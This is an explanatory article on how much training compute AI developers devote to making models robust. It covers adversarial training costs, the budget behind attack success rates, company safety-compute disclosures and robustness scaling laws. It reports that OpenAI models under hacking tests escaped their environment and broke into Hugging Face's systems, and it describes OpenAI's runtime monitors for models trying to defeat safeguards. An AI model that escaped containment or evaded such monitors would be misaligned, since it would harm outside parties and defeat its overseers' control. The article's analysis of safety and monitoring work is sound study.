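# How much of a model's training compute should go to making it robust

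## What robustness means and how a share of compute is counted

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail. A robust spam filter still catches junk mail when the sender adds a few odd words, and a robust chatbot refuses to help with a crime however the user phrases the request. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) noted in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that even the most advanced language models remain open to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads), despite concerted work to stop both.

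Developers can make a model somewhat more robust by using more compute, meaning calculation, which they measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), GPU-hours (hours of use of an AI chip) or money. The same compute could make the model more capable instead, so every developer has to divide it between the two. Attackers can use compute too. When people say that a company puts some percentage of its compute into robustness, they often mean different things by both the compute that goes to robustness and the total.

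### The stages of building a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it has not been trained to refuse requests. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, describes post-training as a way to improve reasoning and reduce harmful responses. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

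Most deliberate work to make the model itself robust happens in post-training. Pretraining a bigger model helps less reliably. Howe and colleagues found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail, finds weaknesses, but the model gets more robust only when the developer trains it on what the red team found.

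Other defences sit outside the model, such as safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for harmful content. They use compute during their own training and again for every message they check. The checking happens during serving, the last stage, when the finished model answers customers. A developer can also use run-time compute at this stage on the model itself, for instance by having it reason for longer before it answers.

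### How much compute a training run uses

The usual estimate for a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced it, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, sets out where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Training then works backward through the model to find how the error would change if each parameter changed. This costs about twice as much, because the calculation has to cover the inputs to every layer as well as the parameters. That makes 4 more.

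Take the largest model in Pythia, a family of open research models, with about 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

Large commercial runs use about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. They assume that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. At 25% of theoretical speed and $2 an hour, the Pythia run would take about 24,000 GPU-hours and cost a little under $50,000.

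The formula is rough. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically under 10% of the total. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and the ordinary training computation. That adds up to about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

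### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that someone built to make it fail. Much of the early work was on image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as one optimisation problem inside another. For a training set of *n* examples it comes to

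$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta, \; x_i + \delta_i, \; y_i)$$

Each example has an input *x*, such as a photograph, and a correct label *y*. The subscript *i* numbers the examples, and dividing the sum by *n* gives their average. The model's parameters are θ, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as all those that move each pixel by no more than some small amount. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change, and the developer looks for parameters that minimize the average of these losses. If that average were close to zero, almost no change in *S* could fool the model, though changes outside *S* still might.

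Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Calculate which small change to each input would raise the loss, and make that change, staying inside *S*.
3. Repeat the second step until it has run *K* times.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.
5. Move on to the next batch.

Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much computation as one ordinary parameter update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that training with *K* search steps and one update per batch therefore takes roughly *K* + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. The paper's measured times are somewhat lower than this estimate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ordinary training took 780 minutes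 and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long rather than the estimated 8. On the harder CIFAR-100, two steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and seven steps took 6.4 times as long.

By the *K* + 1 rule, a seven-step run uses seven-eighths of its compute for the search. The robustness share (compute used to make a model robust, divided by all the compute used to train it) is then about 88%.

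For language models the share can be very small, because a developer can leave pretraining unchanged and do adversarial training afterwards on far fewer examples. Howe and colleagues did this with classifiers built from Pythia and the newer Qwen2.5 family. In each round they attacked a random part of the training data, added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They also searched longer for attacks as the rounds went on, since weak attacks rarely work on a model already trained on them.

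One round of adversarial training takes little compute. No example was much longer than 1,000 tokens, so a round trained on about a million tokens at most, or 0.0003% of the 300 billion used to pretrain Pythia. The search for attacked examples adds a significant amount of compute, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the program has to try many substitutions. Even so, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, including the search, was enough to cut the success rate of one attack on the Pythia spam filters from 50% to under 10%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that much chip time costs about fifty cents at the prices above.

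The task was narrow, and the models faced the same kind of attack they had trained on, so the result does not mean that fifty cents makes a chatbot safe. Further rounds kept lowering the success rate, so 0.001% was enough to show a benefit but was not the largest share worth using.

### Attack success rate needs a budget beside it

The 50% and 10% in that result are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model fails under a stated attack and budget. For classifiers, Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model got right before the attack and measure the fraction it gets wrong afterwards. Without this restriction, a filter that was bad at spotting spam would look insecure. For chat models, they start with harmful requests that the model refused, apply the attack to those requests, and have another language model judge whether the attacked model now answers.

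An attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the attacker's budget. Suppose each attempt on a chatbot has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is then 63% with 100 attempts and nearly 100% with 1,000. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model. Real attempts are not independent, but Howe and colleagues also found that success rose smoothly with attacker compute, whether or not the model had been through adversarial training.

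The type of attack matters as much. Shafahi and colleagues note that image classifiers trained only against one-step attacks resist those attacks but fail against multi-step ones, so a test with the weaker method would overstate their robustness. Mądry and colleagues compare the problem to cryptography, where security guarantees apply only against an opponent with a stated limit on computing power.

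In the spam result, the attacker's compute budget for each message was a millionth of pretraining compute. The defender's adversarial training therefore used, in total, only about ten times as much compute as the attack on a single email. However, the attacker needs that compute again for every new message, whereas the defender trains only once.

### One company, three shares

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It uses 2,000 units of compute in a year, of which 1,000 go to R&D (research, experiments and training) and the rest mostly to serving customers. The final training run of its main model uses 120 of the R&D units, including 2 for making the model robust. Safety work of every kind uses 60 units. These include the 2 for robustness, and the other 58 are used for work such as testing for dangerous abilities, training safeguard classifiers and studying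 how models work inside.

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness share of the final training run | 2 ÷ 120 | 1.7% |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Safety share of total compute | 60 ÷ 2,000 | 3% |

All three are correct. A critic could add a fourth, robustness training over total compute, and arrive at 0.1%.

The wide gap between 120 and 1,000 is realistic. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies they examined. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Epoch AI uses "training compute" for the final run alone, so a share of training compute in that sense has a far smaller denominator than a share of R&D compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives a figure for a real developer,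 but it is the second measure in the table, and readers cannot work out from it what fraction of any one model's training went to robustness.

A compute share is also a poor guide to effort, because a team of fifty people reading transcripts uses very few GPU-hours. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

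The share can also depend on whether compute is counted in FLOP or in money. Denain and Wu warn that the two are not interchangeable, because some work keeps chips much busier than other work. They assume that reinforcement learning is less efficient than pretraining because so much of it is generating answers. If the invented company's 2 units are FLOP, and its robustness training runs at half the efficiency of the other 118, robustness takes 1.7% of the FLOP and 3.3% of the money.

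### Training that does two jobs

Some compute doesn't fit clearly into one category. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, to write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Even a single lesson can serve more than one purpose. Learning to follow its user and ignore commands buried in a web page makes a model both harder to hijack and a better assistant. Suppose that 10 more of the invented company's 120 units went to this kind of training. Its robustness share would be 1.7% without those units and 10% with them.

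Shafahi and colleagues' method reuses the calculations of ordinary training for the adversarial search. Their eight-replay version took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training, and gave about the same robustness as seven-step adversarial training. Every update used altered images, so one could count the whole run as robustness training, yet it took less than 1% longer than ordinary training. Counting only the extra compute seems better for deciding how to divide a budget, since it measures what the developer gave up, but it requires an estimate of how much compute the run would have used without the defence.

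People who want to slow AI development have had to decide what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would include any research that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and would report safeguard classifiers separately. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to measure exactly and would also rather overcount capabilities than undercount them. Overcounting suits their purpose, and it lowers the safety share. A company that wants to look careful has the opposite incentive and could count the same 10 units as safety.

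## What AI companies have promised, spent and disclosed

No large AI company has published the share of a commercial model's training compute that went to robustness. The public figures cover only related quantities: the post-training compute of a few named models, Anthropic's estimate of the share it devoted to safety over one week, the overhead of a monitoring system at OpenAI, and a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

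### Post-training in named models

Most deliberate robustness training happens in post-training, so post-training's share of compute is a rough upper limit on the share spent on robustness. The limit is rough because developers can also work on safety earlier, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

InstructGPT is an early model with published figures. OpenAI made it in 2022 by post-training GPT-3 on people's example answers and on their rankings of the model's answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10^15 operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. Fine-tuning its largest version on example answers took 4.9 more, and reinforcement learning took 60:

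$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

Little of that 1.8% went toward resisting attackers. OpenAI told the training data's labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to preserve the model's existing skills. InstructGPT wrote fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful ones but more when a prompt asked for toxic ones, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

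DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), reported the GPU-hours for each training stage in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Post-training therefore used 0.2% as much compute as pretraining and cost about $10,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Counting the long-document stage as post-training would raise the percentage to 4.7%. The 5,000 hours exclude the training of a separate reasoning model that wrote some of the post-training examples.

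Post-training grew quickly after that. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same pretrained model and learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 147,000 GPU-hours, including 101,000 for an experimental forerunner. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget more than 10% the size of the pretraining budget. In July 2025, xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at the scale of pretraining.

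| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | no figure | no figure | over 10% |

The upper limit on robustness training rose more than fiftyfold between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but this doesn't show that robustness training itself grew. Most of the new compute went to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, programming and using software tools. If safety fine-tuning stayed the same size while the rest of post-training grew, its share of post-training fell.

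DeepSeek-R1 allows a somewhat tighter estimate. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek rewarded general helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400. If every step took equally long and this stage used all of the 41,000 GPU-hours that went to R1's own reinforcement learning, those 400 steps would have taken under 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than 0.4% of pretraining. That figure includes the training for helpfulness and leaves out any refusals among the fine-tuning examples. It covers harmlessness in general, and DeepSeek gives no separate figure for resisting jailbreaks.

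These numbers are small, but even a small budget can include some robustness training. As a share of pretraining compute, DeepSeek-V3's post-training was nearly 200 times as large as the adversarial training that helped Howe and colleagues' spam filters.

### Anthropic's 6%

The best-known figure for a whole company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic said it included the division of compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics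 to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. According to IT之家, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it did not count work as safety work if that work also advanced capabilities, and it left out the separate pool of compute that runs its safeguard classifiers.

Training against prompt injections could count as dual-purpose work and fall outside the 6%, as the classifiers do. A company could therefore double its spending on robustness without changing that figure. The 6% could also consist mostly of research that doesn't directly affect whether current models resist attack, such as studies of models' inner workings.

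News reports of the same disclosure disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share of research done by AI agents, which would be twice the 6% share for Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all R&D compute used for research by AI agents, which would not be a measure of safety work. Both reports agree on the 6%, so that figure is safer to quote.

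A single week is a short period to measure, because Anthropic can move compute between uses quickly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the company's securities filing, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Suppose that safety work uses a steady 60 units a week. Its share of R&D compute is 7.5% in a quiet week, when R&D uses 800 units in total, but 4.6% in a week when a large training run raises that total to 1,300. An average over a year would be more informative.

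Anthropic produced these figures itself and chose the categories. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter version, in which companies log the GPU-hours of every workload so that auditors can verify the published shares. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, so the 6% describes a company that is still competing with other developers for speed.

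### Comparing R&D compute with a training run

Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute, so 6% of R&D compute is more than 6% of the compute used in those runs. Denain and Wu looked at three companies. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D compute spending from documents both companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final runs and matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development some months before releasing it.

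The last column of this table shows how large safety work at 6% of R&D compute would be relative to the final training runs if Anthropic divided its R&D as each of these companies did.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of it | Safety work at 6% of R&D, relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 63% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 49% |
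| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 27% |

A company that devotes 6% of its R&D compute to safety might be using between a quarter and two-thirds as much compute for safety as for final training runs. Almost none of that safety compute has to be used on the models the company releases.

Post-training is a very small share of a company's R&D compute. InstructGPT's post-training took just under 1.8% of the model's total compute, including pretraining. At a company where final runs take 10% of R&D compute, the same share would be less than 0.2% of R&D compute. A company that used 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, like DeepSeek with V3.2, would use between about 1% and 2% of its R&D compute to post-train its final models, and only part of that would go to robustness.

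These ratios are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the training compute in the estimate for MiniMax, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its final runs would take about 12% of R&D spending, close to the shares at the other two companies. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees for outside compute services and leaves out hardware the company owns. The final runs' share would be larger if measured in FLOP rather than money, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting.

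Safety's share of total compute is even smaller than its share of R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five large developers, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving models, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. At an even split, 6% of R&D compute is 3% of the total. Gan cites an unnamed lab whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. If that 73% were all R&D, 6% of it would be 4.4% of the total.

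Company accounts may eventually settle some of this. Denain and Wu found stock-market documents their best source so far, and they hoped for more from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. Anthropic has since filed, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. If safety work took the same 6% share of R&D compute in those months as it did in July, it cost less than about $540 million, which is 6% of the whole bill, because R&D was only part of that bill.

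That is still a lot of money, and the filing is written for investors, not for people who worry about AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business. A company has a reason to make its safety spending look large in a policy paper and modest in a prospectus. The usual accounting categories don't show safety spending separately, either. Epoch AI divided the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and for Anthropic it could not separate out staff.

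### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI's most specific recent figure covers something that Anthropic's 6% may largely leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, internal tests suggested that Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, might have reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and expanded the system that monitors its models while they run.

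OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use more compute and read the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole course of the session. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

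OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer or during training and testing. Monitoring is mandatory when any model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Since August 7, it has also covered all other tool use by Astra.

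The 20% is an overhead on monitored inference, not a share of OpenAI's total compute or its training compute. In the count of operations for reinforcement learning given earlier, writing the answers takes about 2 of every 10 operations per parameter per token. A 20% overhead therefore adds 0.4 operations, which is 4% of the FLOP for the whole stage and a somewhat larger share of its cost. For the company as a whole, the overhead depends on how much of its compute is monitored inference. If the figure were a third of R&D compute, the overhead would be nearly 7% of R&D compute, about the size of Anthropic's entire safety share.

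Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, so the compute has to come out of other uses. The monitors check whether OpenAI's own models are gaining unauthorised access, stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards. They limit the damage when training has failed to prevent this behaviour, but they do not make the models more robust, so the overhead of about 20% belongs in the safety share of compute and not in the robustness share.

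Anthropic's September disclosure covers similar monitoring but reports it in numbers of events rather than GPU-hours. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that its real-time monitors had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. OpenAI says that its security work brought great cost and delay to its research, but a compute share would not capture its pause because delay doesn't use compute.

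### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The most famous number in this area comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had in July 2023, so it did not promise 20% of anything it acquired later. "Over the next four years" does not specify how much was due in any one year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that nobody ever told the team whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the last.

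The difference is large when a company is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and its compute then tripled every year.

| Year | Total compute | Share if it gave 20 units a year | Share if it gave 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, the pledge would have shrunk to less than 1% of the company's compute by the fourth year.

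By May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and the company had moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could request extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of compute budgets, but these sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, and some could lose their shares in the company by speaking, but their account agrees with Leike's public statement.

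In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The original text partly supports this reading, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. It had never promised all 20% to the Superalignment team, so a small allocation to that team does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its commitment.

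The restatement did change the purpose, though. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, including work against misuse. If all safety work counts, the 20% includes compute that OpenAI would have used anyway, such as for training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. Altman's version also dropped the words that tied the promise to the compute of July 2023. Read literally, his version was a much larger promise. If OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, 20% of the total would be 40% of R&D compute.

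In 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that the team had received between 1% and 2%. This fits with Kahn's sources and is far below what most readers of the announcement would have expected, though the loosest reading of the pledge would allow it for the first three years. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it will meet the pledge, and outsiders have no published accounts to check. The amount that went to robustness is unknown. The 2023 announcement mentions robustness, but uses the word to mean an automated search for problematic behaviour in a model, which is closer to testing than to training.

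Outsiders could check a promise about compute only if it specified the total, the dates and the kinds of work that count. OpenAI's promise specified the percentage and the four-year period but left the rest open, so supporters and critics could calculate the amount differently.

### Publication counts and company surveys

Companies disclose so little about compute that some people count their publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. A language model read each title and estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, and the analysis fitted a trend over time for each company. Surprisingly, Anthropic's safety share fell steadily. The essay suggests that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank the two equally.

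It also offers an innocent explanation, that Anthropic may do as much safety research as ever while the people who build products such as its coding tool publish more than they used to. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one or two posts can shift a year's share by many percentage points.

Even with a large sample, a count of publications would be a poor guide to compute, because a paper that took an afternoon on one chip counts as much as one that needed thousands of chips. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Robustness may be an exception, because explaining exactly how a defence works helps attackers.

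The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the large developers on published evidence and on the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire can reveal practices that companies have not made public, but answering is voluntary, some developers have not replied, and the institute cannot inspect a company's systems to check the answers. The grades cover matters such as risk assessment, governance and whistleblower policies. A developer's grade need not reflect the share of its compute that goes to safety, so the index cannot replace a figure in GPU-hours.

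## Experiments on image classifiers

Company disclosures cannot show how much robustness an extra unit of compute adds. Researchers have measured this directly on image classifiers, and they used such experiments to fit the first scaling laws for robustness, which are formulas that predict a model's robustness from its size, data or compute. Image classifiers came first because researchers had already agreed on the rules of attack. A digital image is a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, and under the most common rule the attacker may change each number by up to 8. Researchers had also settled on a standard test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

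RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their results on AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. The leaderboard's example of an ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

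In the CIFAR-10 experiments below, compute means all the training compute of one model.

### Why robustness should need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does in a simple artificial problem. Each example is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two classes. One class centres on a point θ and the other on −θ, and Gaussian noise scatters the examples around these centres. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate is proportional to *d*^(1/4), so it is hard to tell the class from any single number. Using all *d* numbers together, a learner can classify new examples with 99% accuracy after seeing only one labelled example.

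Now suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to ε, where ε is at most about a quarter. The number of examples *n* that a learner needs then lies in the range

$$c_1 \frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\, \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, a learner does little better than guessing under attack, whatever algorithm it uses and however much compute it has. A few noisy examples give only a blurred idea of where θ lies. As far as the learner can tell, the two classes are overlapping clouds whose centres differ slightly in each coordinate, and the attacker can shift both clouds onto the same spot.

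A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the square root of that is about 55. This does not mean that robustness takes 55 times as many photographs, because photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution and the constants are unspecified. The kind of data also matters a great deal. Schmidt and colleagues studied another problem in which every number is either +1 or −1. There the learner can undo the attack by rounding each number to the nearer value, and one example is again enough.

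This may explain why MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, was so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the model classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of new ones, which suggests it had too few training examples.

The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary misclassification, which takes labels to correct, and how often the attack changes the model's answer, which a developer can reduce with unlabeled images. However, more data may not remove every drawback of robustness. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple problems extra data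 widens the gap in error between robust and ordinary models before eventually narrowing it.

### Why robustness should need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made a similar argument about model size. Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant means that small changes to an image cannot move the answer far. For a model *f* with *p* parameters and *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, they proved that

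$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here σ² is the noise in the labels, the part that nobody could predict from the inputs, and γ is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ².

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the parameters are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. A smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match a list of noisy labels. For one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the chance of matching all *n* labels is at most about *e*^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* distinct functions, so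 one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

Fitting *n* examples takes about *n* parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*, where *d* is the dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke applied this formula to real datasets but warned that doing so was highly speculative. For images, *d* should probably be the effective dimension, which is much smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST, they predicted that a robust model would need 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. Earlier experiments had shown robust accuracy rising steeply at about 2 × 10^5 parameters and still improving at 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger images, they predicted 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. Robust ImageNet models at the time had between 10^8 and 10^9.

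Later work relaxed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the data used in the second-to-last step, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as classifiers. The law still applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the data. A developer can avoid reaching that point by stopping training earlier, and a model that sees each of many millions of images only once may never reach it.

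Training compute grows with the product of model size and the amount of data, so a defence that needs a larger model and more data should take a lot of compute. Neither theorem gives the amount of compute needed for a given gain in robust accuracy, so researchers had to measure it.

### What 320 training runs showed

In six years, the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from the 44% of Mądry and colleagues' model to 71%. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, investigated how much further compute could raise it. They trained 320 models, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The models had between 36 million and 266 million parameters, and the researchers varied the number of attack steps in training, the loss function, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. They then sorted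 the runs into 19 bands by compute, took the best model in each band, and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = k \times C^{0.01}$$

where *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would lift a model from 60% to 61.4%. The electricity bill would rise about ninefold.

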